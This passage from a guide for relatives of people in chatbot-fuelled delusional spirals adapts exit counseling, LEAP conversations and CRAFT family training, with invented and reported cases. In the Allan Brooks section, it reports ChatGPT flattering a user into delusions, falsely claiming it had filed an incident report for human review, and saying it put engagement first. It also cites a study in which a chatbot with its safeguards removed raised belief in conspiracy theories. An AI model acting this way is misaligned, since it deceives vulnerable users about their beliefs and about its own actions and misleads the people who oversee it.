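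The consultants say that an intervention may be unethical if nobody has arranged emotional and practical support for afterwards. Under the code they helped to write, counselors need only be aware of mental health services. The consultants' argument is persuasive when the person is in no immediate danger, because a successful intervention can leave someone without friends, a home or a purpose within a week. But if the group is starving its members, waiting for a perfect support plan could do more harm.

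### Outside critics and a neutral alternative

Two evangelical critics of cults, William Alnor and Ronald Enroth, investigated about 15 leading exit counselors in 1992 and concluded that only a few seemed to work with integrity. They objected to the secrecy, the lack of qualifications and fees that could exceed $20,000. They also complained that some evangelical counselors thought it unethical to steer cult members towards correct biblical doctrine. Most secular critics would count that in the counselors' favour. Lalich, a sympathetic colleague who worked on a couple of cases with Ryan and Kelly in the 1990s, also felt uneasy about how much the process interfered in people's lives.

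Anthony made a more basic criticism, arguing that people join authoritarian groups because the moral confusion of modern life distresses them. A therapist who blames brainwashing never addresses that distress, so the person may go back or join something similar. Anthony cites a dissertation in which former members who had psychotherapy took more responsibility for their conversion than those who were deprogrammed.

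Anthony's alternative was voluntary counseling that took no side on members' beliefs. A centre in Berkeley, California, planned to offer it along with public lectures, family mediation and a telephone hotline. Counselors would present a full range of views about the new religions and treat none as definitive. Anthony expected members to come once they no longer feared that counseling would do more harm than the problem it was meant to treat. His article describes the plan, including an evaluation over the first three years, but has no results.

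The proposal was less neutral than it sounded. Anthony hoped converts would come to hold their beliefs more symbolically and less literally, which a convert who took scripture literally would probably call taking a side. Still, the approach suits beliefs that nobody can prove or disprove. A counselor can leave open whether a chatbot has a soul and ask what the person gains and loses from the relationship. But it would be wrong to stay neutral if the chatbot had told someone they could safely stop taking insulin.

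### How little anyone knows about results

Kent and Szimhart wrote in 2002 that researchers had only the vaguest ideas about what made an intervention succeed. Counselors kept some of their methods secret so that groups could not prepare members for them, and only about half a dozen people in North America did the work full time. The preface to the 1996 code says that many people considered exit counseling at least as effective as deprogramming, but it gives no figures for exit counseling.

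Individual successes are hard to check. Neves could not speak to any of Ryan and Kelly's former clients, although some colleagues said they had seen the method work. One family published a full account. Rick Larsen, an Australian, hired Ryan and Szimhart in 1993 to talk to his wife, Helen, who had changed her name to Xanthe and moved more than 2,000 miles to follow a small group called Extra-Terrestrial Earth Mission. She left the group, but the counseling may not have caused her to leave, since many members leave without any help. Members willing to spend three days discussing their group may also have already been closer to leaving than most.

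### What carries over from groups to chatbots

Groups and chatbots can both make a person feel chosen. Ryan and Kelly say that every group they deal with offers its member something the family may not appreciate, and a chatbot's praise may offer the same to someone who feels overlooked. But groups also make demands. The wife in the priest case slept only a few hours a night and spent hundreds of hours recruiting, and Ryan had her husband wait until she was miserable before telling her, "You gave it a good shot". A chatbot rarely exhausts its user like this, so the user may never feel that kind of disappointment.

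Cults and chatbots can both isolate people. Some cults gradually cut off a member's ties to outsiders. A chatbot can isolate someone without any rule against seeing relatives. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) describes a feedback loop that deepens both the user's apparent relationship with the chatbot and their isolation. Families may therefore find that nobody has forbidden contact and that the person prefers talking to the chatbot.

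Exit counselors learn a group's language because ordinary words can acquire new meanings inside it, and this practice carries over well to chatbot users. A colleague of Ryan and Kelly told Neves that in one group, "victim" had become a badge of honour. Gizmodo's *The Cult of the Chatbot Is Rising* describes people who have spiritual experiences with different companies' chatbots and keep encountering the same words, such as "recursion", "resonance" and "lattice". A relative can likewise ask what "resonance" means to the person before objecting to it. Many absorbed users also share cult members' sense of mission, which can make both groups treat their families' worries as minor compared with their work.

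Deprogrammers and exit counselors could show a cult member court records or a guru's bank statements, but a chatbot has no leader whose private life can disillusion a follower. The faults of the company that made the chatbot are a poor substitute. Moore and colleagues found users who believed that the AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide against it. Telling such a person about the company's faults might confirm the belief. The user has also helped create the story, so they would know that an account in which the chatbot did everything was wrong.

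Most absorbed users have no fellow members, but people who share the spiritual ideas called Spiralism find one another on Reddit and Discord and spread them together, according to The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into*. For them, the comparison with a cult is closer, and a counselor could study the community in the usual way. Someone whose only companion is the chatbot has fewer friends to lose by stopping. CREST's *Twist how beliefs may come and go* explains that a member's investments and sacrifices add up to exit costs over time. A chatbot user can build these up too, for example by giving up a job or telling everyone about a discovery.

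A chatbot has no fixed doctrine, which makes its claims harder to argue against. A counselor can prepare a list of contradictions in a church's scripture, but a chatbot can produce a new explanation for each objection within seconds. Chatbot users also have no physical meeting place to leave. Osler told Nautilus in *Why You're More Likely to Develop AI-Psychosis than to Join a Cult* (2026), "I don't carry a cult tailored to agree with me in my pocket", but said that she does carry the chatbot Claude. She added that people who reinforce a false belief still have their own perspective on the world, while a chatbot conversation always centres on the user.

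Many chatbot users also need the product for work. A former Hare Krishna devotee can avoid the temple for good, but a translator or programmer may have to keep using the chatbot. Success would then mean using it without returning to the old conversation, and exit counselors have little experience helping people do that.

### A partner who believes the chatbot is a spirit

Marcus and Nora are invented. Their situation resembles one in FlowingData's *When AI chatbots affect real relationships* (2025), which quotes a teacher whose partner of seven years first used ChatGPT to organise his schedule. Within four or five weeks he was crying as he read its messages aloud, and ChatGPT was calling him a "spiral starchild".

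Marcus runs a small design business and uses a chatbot for invoices and client emails. He has become convinced that an ancient spirit speaks through it and has chosen him as its messenger. He sleeps and eats normally, but he has dropped two clients and wants to spend the couple's savings on a retreat. Nora has no reason to think this is an emergency, though a clinician should still consider whether Marcus is ill.

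An exit counselor's opening questions also apply to chatbot users, and Nora can answer them herself even if she can't find a counselor who knows about chatbots. CultNews describes an intake form of about 50 questions on the person's background, involvement and immediate situation. Nora should write down how Marcus has changed, keeping the clients he has lost separate from her dislike of his new religion. Langone and Martin tell families to ask whether they are acting mainly for the other person's welfare or only for their own psychological needs. An exit counselor would not take the case if Marcus had only started believing in spirits.

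**The research changes** because there is no guru to investigate. Nora needs to learn why chatbots agree with their users, what this one remembers, and whether the company updated it around the time the spirit appeared. She also needs to know what the spirit has told Marcus. Since he already reads its messages aloud, she can ask to hear more. If he has joined an online community of believers, she can research it as she would any other group.

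Exit counseling's practice of preparing relatives also applies to chatbot users. Nora might choose Marcus's brother and an old friend, and all three should agree not to mock him. They need not find 50 things to appreciate, but they should find some. For example, Marcus may be writing again for the first time in years, or feel that his life matters. They should also learn the words he uses for what is happening and decide who will speak about money, so that he doesn't hear the same complaint three times.

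When Nora invites Marcus to talk, she should tell him who will be there, what they want to discuss and that he can stop whenever he likes. Surprising him would be riskier than surprising most cult members, because he can ask the chatbot about it on the spot. If it has already warned him that others will try to silence the spirit, three people waiting in his living room will look like proof. Nora could wait for a moment of doubt, as Ryan and Kelly do, perhaps after a prophecy fails or an update changes the spirit's voice. She should be gentle then, because Marcus may be grieving.

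**Exit counseling talks only partly suit chatbot users.** Exit counseling takes a member away from the group for several days, but Marcus can consult the chatbot over lunch and come back with a reply to every objection. Everyone could agree to leave their phones in another room during each conversation, though Nora cannot insist on this. Marcus may also find several short talks over a few weeks easier to accept than three full days.

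The relatives could invite a former user in place of a former cult member, provided Marcus knows who it is. They could also offer a demonstration in which his brother and his friend each open a new conversation with the chatbot, one writing as a believer in the spirit and the other as a sceptic, and Marcus compares the answers. If the chatbot agreed with both, he would see the flattery for himself. This is an untested suggestion, and Marcus could reply that the spirit reveals itself only to him.

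**The leaving step does not carry over, and aftercare has to change.** Marcus has no group to leave, and his business still needs the software. He could agree to use it only for invoices and emails, with a separate account and no stored memories, but his conversations with the spirit would still be a few clicks away. A centre for former cult members could help with grief and embarrassment, but he would still have the same laptop at home. He may have more in common with the people described in NPR (2026), who have been through attachments or delusions involving chatbots and now support one another. Singer and Lalich's estimate of six to 24 months is based on people leaving cults, so Nora cannot use it to predict how long he will need.

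Marcus may hear all of this and still believe in the spirit. An exit counselor would accept that decision, and Nora could still keep her share of the savings out of the retreat. The Open University's *How to get someone out of a cult* advises relatives of deeply committed members to stay in touch, even if only at birthdays and Christmas. Nora lives with Marcus, so she can have dinner with him most nights and sometimes ask what the spirit has been saying.

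## Talking with someone who believes the chatbot

Nora can spend weeks listening to Marcus talk about his spirit, but he will eventually ask whether she believes in it. Clinicians who treat people with delusions teach ways to respond other than arguing or pretending to agree, which many relatives think are their only options. The evidence for these methods comes from people with psychotic illness in general, not from chatbot users.

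### LEAP, step by step

The American psychologist Xavier Amador developed LEAP (Listen, Empathize, Agree, Partner) for talking with people who have a serious mental illness but do not think they are ill. Such a person has no reason to accept help with a problem they don't believe they have, so a relative using LEAP looks for a problem they both recognise. The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* reports that volunteers at the Human Line Project, which supports chatbot users and their families, use LEAP.

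Suppose the engineer who believes that he and a chatbot have found a new source of energy is named Daniel, and his wife is named Ruth. Ruth asks him to explain the discovery and listens without correcting him. When he stops, she says, "So as you see it, the device gives out more energy than it takes in, and neither agency has written back." Daniel agrees and says the agencies are probably afraid of it. Ruth has shown that she was listening, and by describing the belief as his, she has avoided saying that he is right.

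Next she empathises, which means responding to what he feels. "Three weeks of work and not one reply," she says. "That sounds lonely." She doesn't say that it must be awful to be suppressed, because that would also accept his explanation for the silence.

Daniel then asks, "Do you believe me?" Amador advises relatives to promise an answer but delay it, so that the person can say more before hearing a disagreement. Ruth says, "I'll tell you what I think, but can you first show me how you tested it?" When he asks again, she follows Amador's advice to apologise, admit that she could be wrong and agree to disagree: "I'm sorry, I know you were hoping for a yes. I don't think it works. I'm no physicist, so I could be wrong. I don't want us to fall out over it."

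The third step is to agree on whatever they can, which doesn't require compromising on the physics. Ruth says Daniel would surely want to know if there was a mistake, and he says of course he would. They also agree that he is exhausted and that they need his salary.

Finally, they decide together what to do. Daniel will show his calculations to a former colleague on Tuesday, after writing down what result would convince him that the device doesn't work. Until then, he will answer his manager and shut the laptop at midnight.

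In a real conversation, Daniel may refuse to involve the colleague, and then Ruth may have to go on listening for another week. He may also notice the technique, especially if she repeats everything back in the same soothing voice. A more serious problem is that Amador designed LEAP largely to help people accept treatment. If Ruth sees Tuesday's meeting only as a way of getting Daniel to a psychiatrist, she isn't really his partner, and it would be more honest to tell him that she would also like him to see a doctor about his sleep. If he shows the signs of an emergency, she should get help at once and leave the conversation for later.

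### What trials say about LEAP

Evidence that LEAP works is limited. *Family psychoeducation to support patients with psychotic illness* describes a pilot in which 14 family carers attended nine weekly two-hour sessions by video. Four of the nine modules taught skills, including LEAP and exercises from another therapy, while others covered the biology of psychosis, addiction and the family's own emotions. The researchers followed the families for two years, but the pilot had no comparison group, so any improvement could have come from another part of the course, from medication or from the passage of time.

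Motivational interviewing is a related method, in which the listener draws out a person's own reasons for changing. *Motivational Interviewing for Loved Ones in Early Psychosis* tested four one-hour training sessions and two practice calls with 31 carers. Of these, 94% completed at least three sessions, and 84% said they would "definitely" recommend the training to a friend in a similar position. These figures don't measure whether the people the carers look after did better.

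A much larger trial of another related method was disappointing. In *Adherence therapy for people with schizophrenia* (2006), Gray and colleagues randomly assigned 409 patients in four European cities to either health education or up to eight sessions of a therapy that drew on motivational interviewing. A year later, the therapy had improved their quality of life no more than health education had. Clinicians delivered the therapy, so the result may not apply to relatives, but it is a reason not to expect much from a better way of talking. LEAP is still worth trying because the family has little to lose and needn't be dishonest. If it fails, that doesn't mean the family did it badly.

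### Acknowledging a feeling without endorsing the belief

When Marcus reads out a message from the spirit, Nora can say, "You sound happier than you have in years," if that is true. But saying "I'm so proud it chose you" would tell him that she believes in the spirit. If she is unsure about a sentence, she can ask herself whether Marcus would feel deceived if he later learned exactly what she thought.

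Whether Nora should use Marcus's vocabulary is harder to judge. "What did the spirit say today?" is a natural question if he knows she doesn't believe in the spirit, much as an atheist might ask a friend what the priest said. If she has never told him, he may reasonably take the question to mean that she now believes in it too. She therefore has to tell him what she thinks at least once, but she doesn't have to keep repeating it.

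Some relatives pretend to believe, and the best argument for this is that it keeps the peace and preserves contact. Carers of people with dementia sometimes do the same, because a person with advanced dementia may forget a correction within minutes and be distressed by it all over again. Marcus, however, will remember what Nora said. He would treat her agreement as more evidence that the spirit is real, and if he found out she had been pretending, he would have good reason to doubt her later reassurances. Nora would also be giving up the one thing she can offer that the chatbot hasn't in months of agreeing with him, which is honest disagreement.

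A relative might be justified in lying if it were the only way to get someone out of immediate danger, for the same reason that Mill would let a bystander seize a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. The relative would still owe the person an explanation afterwards.

Family and friends can keep in contact without pretending to agree, though they may need patience with a project that makes no sense. Etienne Brisson, who founded the Human Line Project, had a relative who believed he had created a sentient AI. The Logic reports that within a week of announcing this, the man had cut off the whole family except Brisson, who he hoped would work on the project with him. Brisson still couldn't talk him out of his belief. According to Briefly's *How chatbots are coaching vulnerable users into crisis*, the AI had an answer for everything Brisson said, and the man spent 21 days in hospital.

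### Whether facts can change someone's mind

Evidence may help even if shaming someone backfires. Families often hear that they should never argue with a delusion because arguing only strengthens it, but some of that advice is about avoiding contempt. Micky Small, who twice went to meet a soulmate that ChatGPT had invented, now offers relatives an email course, *Supporting Someone in an AI Spiral*, which is advertised as explaining why shame and "just stop" backfire. Her advice is plausible, though it comes from one former user.

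In ordinary disagreements, correcting a false belief seldom strengthens it. Wood and Porter tested this in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), in which more than 10,000 people read corrections of false political claims on 52 topics. The corrections didn't strengthen the false beliefs on any topic, and people generally moved at least a little towards the facts.

Tailored evidence can do more to change a belief. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that persuaded them. Participants rated their confidence in the theory from 0 to 100, then had a short written conversation with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to use evidence to argue against the theory with some participants, while with the others it discussed an unrelated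 subject. Arguing about the theory reduced belief in it by about 20% on average. The reduction lasted at least two months and occurred even among people whose belief was deeply entrenched.

The same team then varied the chatbot's instructions to find out what made the conversations work. In *Just the facts*, they reported that the chatbot persuaded people only if it was allowed to use facts and evidence. Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that the conversations worked about equally well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. That is encouraging for a relative, since it suggests that people weren't just deferring to a machine.

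The same method can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had a chatbot argue either for or against a theory the participant was unsure about. With its safeguards removed, the chatbot raised belief when arguing for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it. These experiments suggest that a good conversation can weaken a false belief, but also how a chatbot could have created one.

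These results may not carry over to someone in a delusional spiral. The participants were survey volunteers, recruited without regard to psychosis, who had agreed to discuss their belief. Most believed popular theories that journalists and historians have examined for decades, so the chatbot had plenty of evidence to draw on, whereas nobody has written a rebuttal of Daniel's device. People also don't usually depend on a theory about the moon landings to feel important, but if Daniel stopped believing in his device, he would lose both his discovery and his place in history.

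A 20% reduction also leaves someone who starts at 80 out of 100 at 64, still believing the theory. In the experiments, nothing in particular pushed that person back towards 80 afterwards, but Daniel can return to the chatbot within minutes and ask it to answer every objection. Clinicians generally define a delusion partly by its resistance to evidence, and a man who is manic may not be able to follow a long argument.

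The findings support relatives offering evidence to someone who is willing to look at it. That rules out ambushing the person with articles, which can also be disrespectful for the reasons Tsai gave. Ruth could ask, "Would you like to hear what bothers me about the test?" and drop the subject if Daniel says no. If he says yes, one specific objection he can check will probably help more than a general lecture on how chatbots make things up.

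### Allan Brooks

The best-documented case of this kind of spiral is that of Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Ontario with no history of mental illness. He had used ChatGPT for a couple of years for things like recipes and advice during his divorce. In May 2025, his son asked for a simple explanation of pi, and Brooks passed the question to the chatbot. The conversation moved on to number theory, physics and the nature of reality, and he soon came to believe he was creating a new kind of mathematics.

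Brooks had doubts, and he raised them with ChatGPT. Eight hours into the conversation, he asked whether he was crazy, and the chatbot compared him to people who "stretch the edges of human understanding". According to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), when he pointed out that he hadn't finished high school, the chatbot replied that this was probably why the discovery suited him, since he had a unique perspective.

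The story grew for three weeks to a month, depending on the account. ChatGPT told Brooks that his mathematics could break encryption. He thought that he had found a message from aliens and that the new mathematics had made the chatbot sentient. He stopped eating, his work suffered, and he saw less of his sons. He warned the US National Security Agency and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, and ChatGPT told him that government agencies were watching him.

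Nobody in government replied. The silence made Brooks less certain, though he could have taken it as part of the plot. He then took the claims to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which eventually told him that they were impossible. When he confronted ChatGPT, it said that none of it was real.

Like Small and Nicholls, Brooks had first taken his doubts to the chatbot that was misleading him. Gemini may have helped because it hadn't taken part in those weeks of mutual encouragement. But a second chatbot is a weak test, and Michigan Public reports that other people have had unsettling experiences with Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Brooks could have tested his claim about encryption more directly by asking someone for an encrypted message and trying to read it.

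Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later read the transcripts with Brooks's permission. They run to more than a million words. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), Adler describes how ChatGPT persuaded Brooks that signals from his future self proved he couldn't die, and encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield. When Adler ran OpenAI's own safety tools on the conversation, they repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages.

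Adler also found that ChatGPT kept making false claims after it had admitted the truth. When Brooks asked it to report the conversation to OpenAI, it said it had done so and that the case was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident". OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot file such reports. Brooks then wrote to the company's support team, which explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him. After he complained, a second reply offered general advice about chatbot errors, and a third exchange was no more helpful.

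Families should therefore be wary of getting a chatbot to confess. ChatGPT also told Brooks that its first priority was to keep users engaged at all costs, but a chatbot has no special knowledge of its maker's intentions. The user could get it to retract the confession the next day.

After the spiral ended, Brooks felt deep shame and had suicidal thoughts, and he is now in therapy. When someone's belief collapses, relatives may feel that the danger has passed just when the person most needs them nearby. Brooks is suing OpenAI and works for the Human Line Project, so he has a stake in how people see his story, but the transcripts support the central part of it.

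### How other spirals ended

Small kept believing the chatbot after nobody came to the beach. About a month later, it sent her to meet the soulmate at a bookshop an hour and a half from home. She told CBS News that her spiral ended when nobody came there either.

Other people recognised themselves in someone else's story. James, who lives in upstate New York, had spent $900 on a computer to free ChatGPT, which he thought was alive, from OpenAI. He was a few paragraphs into a newspaper article about Brooks when he realised that the same thing had happened to him. He sent the article to his friends, who replied with messages like "Aw bro, that sucks". Chad Nicholls, the coder whose therapy chatbot kept failing its tests, saw Brooks on television and wondered what the odds were of two people hearing such similar claims.

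An article about a stranger who had a similar experience may persuade someone when arguments don't, because readers draw the conclusion themselves. It especially weakens the belief that one has been specially chosen. A relative could mention the article once and leave it for the person to read, though someone convinced of a conspiracy may see it as part of the cover-up.

Some people break away from a chatbot only after losing a great deal. The National's *AI users are reporting spirals into paranoia, delusion and psychosis* (2025) describes a man named Thomas who began to do so on a night when he was stranded and sleeping rough. A family member helped him get home, and he has since been repaying debts and looking for work. His case shows the value of relatives staying reachable, though it doesn't justify letting someone hit rock bottom, which can kill them.

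Others recover through treatment. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties who came to believe that he could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. He became manic over eight weeks of intense ChatGPT use and went into hospital. His delusions faded gradually after he was discharged, and seven months later he had no symptoms and a full-time job. Better arguments would probably have made little difference while he was manic.

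None of these people describes a relative winning an argument. But they are the ones who recovered and were willing to talk about it, and someone whose sister persuaded them in the first week would probably not make the news. Dex (a pseudonym), a moderator at the Human Line Project, is divorcing his wife, who believes that she talks with spirits through ChatGPT. He once hoped that talking with other people affected by spirals would show him how to reconnect with her, but Michigan Public reports that he has given up that hope.

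### Scientific claims and spiritual ones

A claim can be tested if it rules something out. Daniel says his device gives out more energy than it takes in, so an engineer can measure both, and if the output is no greater than the input, Daniel is wrong. Marcus's claim that a spirit speaks through the chatbot can't be tested this way, because it fits anything the chatbot says. He can interpret an answer as a sign that the spirit is present, and nonsense as the spirit teaching him patience.

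In *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions*, Dupré reports that moderators at the Human Line Project see the same difference. They say that delusions about mathematics or science are convincing but can sometimes be disproved, while spiritual, religious and conspiratorial ones are harder to shift. "How can you tell someone that they're wrong?" Brooks asked. He has since described a third kind to The Hustle, in which the chatbot takes the user's side in a personal conflict and encourages them to feel persecuted. These delusions are especially hard to test, because the user can take a lack of evidence as proof that their enemies hide well.

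Even a clear test may fail to persuade. 404 Media's *How to Talk to Someone Experiencing 'AI Psychosis'* describes David, whose friend Michael had asked online for a second opinion on some code. David found that the code either didn't run or did nothing. They discussed how Michael could know that ChatGPT wasn't lying, but Michael went on talking as if his new physics were obviously true. Ruth therefore asks Daniel to write down what would change his mind before the colleague looks at his work, because afterwards the chatbot can supply an excuse for any result.

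With a spiritual belief, relatives can ask about the parts that concern everyday life. No one could test Small's belief in past lives, but Small could check whether a soulmate walked into a particular bookshop on a particular day. If the spirit tells Marcus that a client will return by Friday, Nora can ask him on Saturday what he thinks of the prediction, without gloating. She can also ask whether the spirit gives good advice about money, and they can discuss that without agreeing on whether spirits exist. Nora may not need Marcus to give up his faith if he leaves the savings alone.

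### The Human Line Project's support groups

Brisson set up the Human Line Project in 2025, after his relative's illness, when he found almost no help for families. It began as a handful of people talking on Reddit and now runs its groups on Discord, an online chat service. Members can write at any hour, so someone awake at three in the morning has an alternative to opening the chatbot. They also meet by audio and video. The group says it offers peer support and doesn't replace therapy.

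The group's moderators meet each applicant on a video call before letting them in. They started doing this after several people who were still deep in a crisis joined and posted long messages, often written by AI, or argued that their beliefs were true. New members write an introduction and read other people's, and many are struck by how alike the stories are.

Former users and relatives have separate channels because they often need different things. People who have just come out of a spiral may want to go over it in detail, and some still speak of their chatbot with reverence. Hearing this can be very painful for a man whose wife has left him for a chatbot's spirits. Both groups can also meet in shared channels and a weekly general call. Dex says that former users have helped him understand how important and closely listened to a person can feel in a spiral. This also made him wonder whether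 he had failed to make his wife feel that way.

Relapse is common enough that the moderators have a routine for it. Brooks described people who join while still half convinced, go back to the chatbot and return three days later. Moderators write to say they are welcome back. Some of those who return spend a few days only reading, or listen to a meeting with their camera and microphone off. Brisson and Brooks both say they have had the most success with people who already doubted their beliefs. Brooks also gets many emails from people who insist that he was never deluded and had been onto something.

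The project had collected nearly 250 cases in late 2025. The latest exact count is 414 cases from 31 countries, a BBC figure from May 2026 cited in Asia Business Daily's *Cases of 'AI-Induced Delusions' Spreading*. The project's support groups have over 300 members according to CBS News and about 400 according to The Hustle, which adds that about 20 people attend meetings each week. Brisson told AFP, in an interview published by Daily Sabah, that most members had used ChatGPT but that he had recently seen more people spiralling with xAI's Grok.

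All of this comes from the group's own reports. Nobody outside it has published a count of how many people join while in a spiral, how many of them come out of it and how many relapse, so there is no independent success rate. If the group works best with people who already have doubts, some of them might have recovered without it. The project also works with researchers, journalists and lawyers suing AI companies, and has invited members to share their stories with some of them. Relatives who join can describe their own experience without naming the other person or posting that person's chats.

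The group is probably more useful to Nora now than to Marcus. While he believes the chatbot, he is unlikely to want to join or to get through the screening call. She could talk to people who have lived with the same problem, and mention the group to him if he begins to doubt.

### Common mistakes

Nobody has measured how much harm these mistakes do. The signs in the table are suggestions, based on the accounts above and on how people usually react to pressure.

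| Mistake | How it may show itself | What to try instead |
|---|---|---|
| Mocking the belief | The person stops mentioning the chatbot but uses it as much as ever | Apologise for the joke and ask a question you want answered |
| Giving an ultimatum, such as "it's me or the chatbot" | The person leaves, or promises to stop and carries on in secret | Say what you will do yourself, such as refusing to lend money |
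| Demanding a confession | The person says "fine, it was all rubbish", and nothing else changes | Ask for one practical change and leave the belief alone |
| Debating at night | The same argument gets louder, and the person goes back to the chatbot instead of to bed | Stop, and agree on a time the next day |
| Arguing by text message | Long, polished replies arrive that don't sound like the person | Talk face to face or by phone |

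The last mistake is specific to chatbots. Briefly reports that some users paste personal messages into the chatbot and send back what it writes, so a brother who thinks he is reasoning with his sister may be arguing with the chatbot, which can keep replying indefinitely.

Someone who is starting to doubt has to give up the belief and also admit to having been fooled, and a triumphant family makes that admission harder. Relatives may be tempted to demand it because they have often been right for months while the person called them narrow-minded. The replies James remembers from his friends were simply sympathetic.

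## Training relatives to change how they respond at home

Someone can stay absorbed by a chatbot for months, and relatives respond to it every day, often by nagging, making excuses or keeping out of the way. Community Reinforcement and Family Training (CRAFT) teaches relatives to change such everyday responses so that the person is more likely to accept treatment. Researchers in the United States developed it for the families of people who drank or took drugs and refused help.

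CRAFT grew out of a treatment for drinkers themselves. That treatment is based on the idea that people stop drinking when sober life becomes more rewarding than drinking (Miller, Meyers and Hiller-Sturmhöfel, 1999, *The Community-Reinforcement Approach*). Drinkers will endure a great deal of hardship to go on drinking, so adding to it seldom works. When a drinker won't see a therapist, a relative can see one instead and use CRAFT to try to change the rewards.

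### What relatives learn

A full course usually has about 12 sessions, though some trials have used half as many. The therapist addresses safety early because a change at home can provoke violence. For example, a man may become angry when his wife starts leaving the room when he is drunk. The therapist asks about past violence, teaches the relative to recognise early warning signs and helps her make a safety plan.

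The relative then identifies what comes before and after the behaviour, which therapists call a functional analysis. *The Community Reinforcement Approach* (Meyers, Roozen and Smith, 2011) gives an example from the original treatment of a man who drinks with friends every day after work. Drinking relieves his stress, and his friends sympathise and laugh with him about his job. A randomly chosen hobby probably wouldn't replace the drinking, because he would still need somewhere to find sympathy and laughter. Relatives also look for ways they have unintentionally kept the problem going.

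Next, they learn to reward alternatives. In another of Meyers and colleagues' examples, a husband likes watching television with his wife after dinner, by which time he has usually been drinking. At breakfast, she tells him that she enjoys these evenings too, but from now on she will join him only when he is sober. If he starts drinking, she politely excuses herself. She has to do this every time, or he will learn that she doesn't mean it.

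Letting natural consequences stand means no longer protecting the person from the results of their behaviour. A mother might stop paying her son's debts or telling his employer that he is ill. This differs from punishment because she adds no penalty of her own.

The relative also prepares to suggest treatment when the person seems open to it, perhaps after he has said he is sick of feeling ill. She needs to be able to get him an appointment quickly, since he may change his mind by the following week. She rehearses what to say and plans how she will cope if he refuses.

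Finally, CRAFT helps relatives with their own lives. Meyers and colleagues describe a mother who has put off finishing her degree to look after a 19-year-old daughter who takes drugs. She might take one course that term and ask a neighbour to check on her daughter on class nights. In the studies they review, relatives became less depressed, angry and anxious whether or not the person entered treatment.

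### Early American trials

An older approach, the Johnson intervention, brings relatives, friends and colleagues together to confront a drinker and press him to accept treatment. Vernon Johnson, an Episcopal priest in recovery from alcohol, invented it in the 1960s, according to Jordan in *Introducing CRAFT*. Other families turn to Al-Anon, a fellowship in which relatives of drinkers support one another.

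In an American trial in the 1990s, 64% of relatives in the CRAFT group brought the drinker into treatment, after an average of four to five sessions. The figure was 30% with the Johnson intervention and 13% with counseling that encouraged relatives to join Al-Anon.

The CRAFT group had only 45 relatives, and the researchers included Meyers, one of CRAFT's developers. The comparison is also unfair to Al-Anon, which teaches relatives to accept that they are powerless over someone else's drinking and doesn't try to get the drinker into treatment. But the poor result for confrontation fits other evidence. Miller and White report in *Confrontation in Addiction Treatment* that no trial in four decades of research had shown confrontational counseling to work, and several had found that it did harm. They were writing about counselors rather than families, and Miller had also helped run the CRAFT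 trial.

A second trial, *A Randomized Trial of Two Methods for Engaging Treatment-Refusing Drug Users* (2002), assigned 90 relatives to CRAFT, CRAFT followed by group meetings, or counseling that encouraged them to attend Al-Anon and its equivalent for relatives of drug users. The drug users entered treatment in 59%, 77% and 29% of cases, respectively. The group meetings may not explain the highest rate, because only about half of the relatives attended them and attendance led no more drug users to enter treatment.

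### Weaker results in later trials

Archer, Harwood and colleagues (2020), in *Community reinforcement and family training and rates of treatment entry*, reviewed 14 studies of CRAFT. Eight were randomised trials, which together compared 11 CRAFT groups with other treatments or controls. On average, CRAFT roughly doubled the proportion of people who entered treatment, which the reviewers defined as attending at least one session. This measure is lenient because it includes people who attended once and never returned. The reviewers also rated 12 of the 14 studies as weak.

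Gambling may be a closer comparison to chatbot use than drinking is, because neither involves a drug. Only 12.5% to 23% of gamblers entered treatment after a relative received CRAFT, and CRAFT did no better than the alternatives. However, four of the five gambling groups relied on a workbook, one of them with telephone support, and the therapists in the fifth had only six hours of training. The review's combined results for gambling and for workbooks are identical, apparently because they come from the same three comparisons, so they can't show whether CRAFT failed because of the gambling or because relatives had little more than a workbook.

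The largest trial took place in ordinary Danish clinics. Hellum, Bilberg and colleagues (2022), in *Primary Outcome from a cluster-randomized trial of three formats*, randomly assigned 18 alcohol treatment centres to offer relatives six individual sessions, six group sessions or only a self-help book. Of the 249 relatives who took part, 60% answered questions three months later. Among those who could say whether the drinker had entered treatment, 29% of those offered sessions said yes, compared with 15% of those given only the book. The difference was not statistically significant and is compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage to a large benefit from the sessions.

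These percentages exclude every relative who didn't reply or didn't know. If none of the missing drinkers entered treatment, the total would be 37 out of 249, or about 15%. The rates would be about 17% with sessions and 8% with the book. These are the lowest possible estimates, since some of the missing drinkers may have entered treatment. By six months, the rates among relatives who replied had reached 43% and 32%, and the difference was again not significant.

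Hellum and colleagues recruited fewer relatives than they had planned, so they could easily have missed a real effect. Treatment for alcohol problems is also free in Denmark and starts within two weeks, so a family course may have less to add. The book was itself a short version of CRAFT, so the trial only compared different amounts of CRAFT.

*'Before, we ended up in conflicts, now we can provide support'* (Siljeholm, Eckerström and colleagues, 2024) describes a Swedish trial that assigned 113 parents to either eight CRAFT sessions or a shorter course of counseling. Their children, aged 18 to 24, were drinking or taking drugs and refusing treatment. Six months later, 33% of the CRAFT parents and 31% of the others reported that their child had entered treatment. Both groups also reported less drinking and drug use and happier relationships, though the trial had no untreated group to show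 what would have happened anyway.

In interviews, ten of the CRAFT parents said the sessions on communication and rewarding good behaviour had helped most. They also wanted their children to get help more quickly once the children were ready for it. Siljeholm and Hammarberg (2025) found in *Potential predictors affecting outcomes in a randomized controlled trial of support programs* that young people who had been in treatment earlier that year were considerably more likely to enter it again. Someone who has never seen a therapist may therefore be harder to persuade to start treatment.

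Overall, the trials favour CRAFT over confrontation but don't show that it is better than other patient, well-organised support. A family that can't find a CRAFT therapist could reasonably start with a self-help book or an ordinary family counsellor.

### Telling the person about the course

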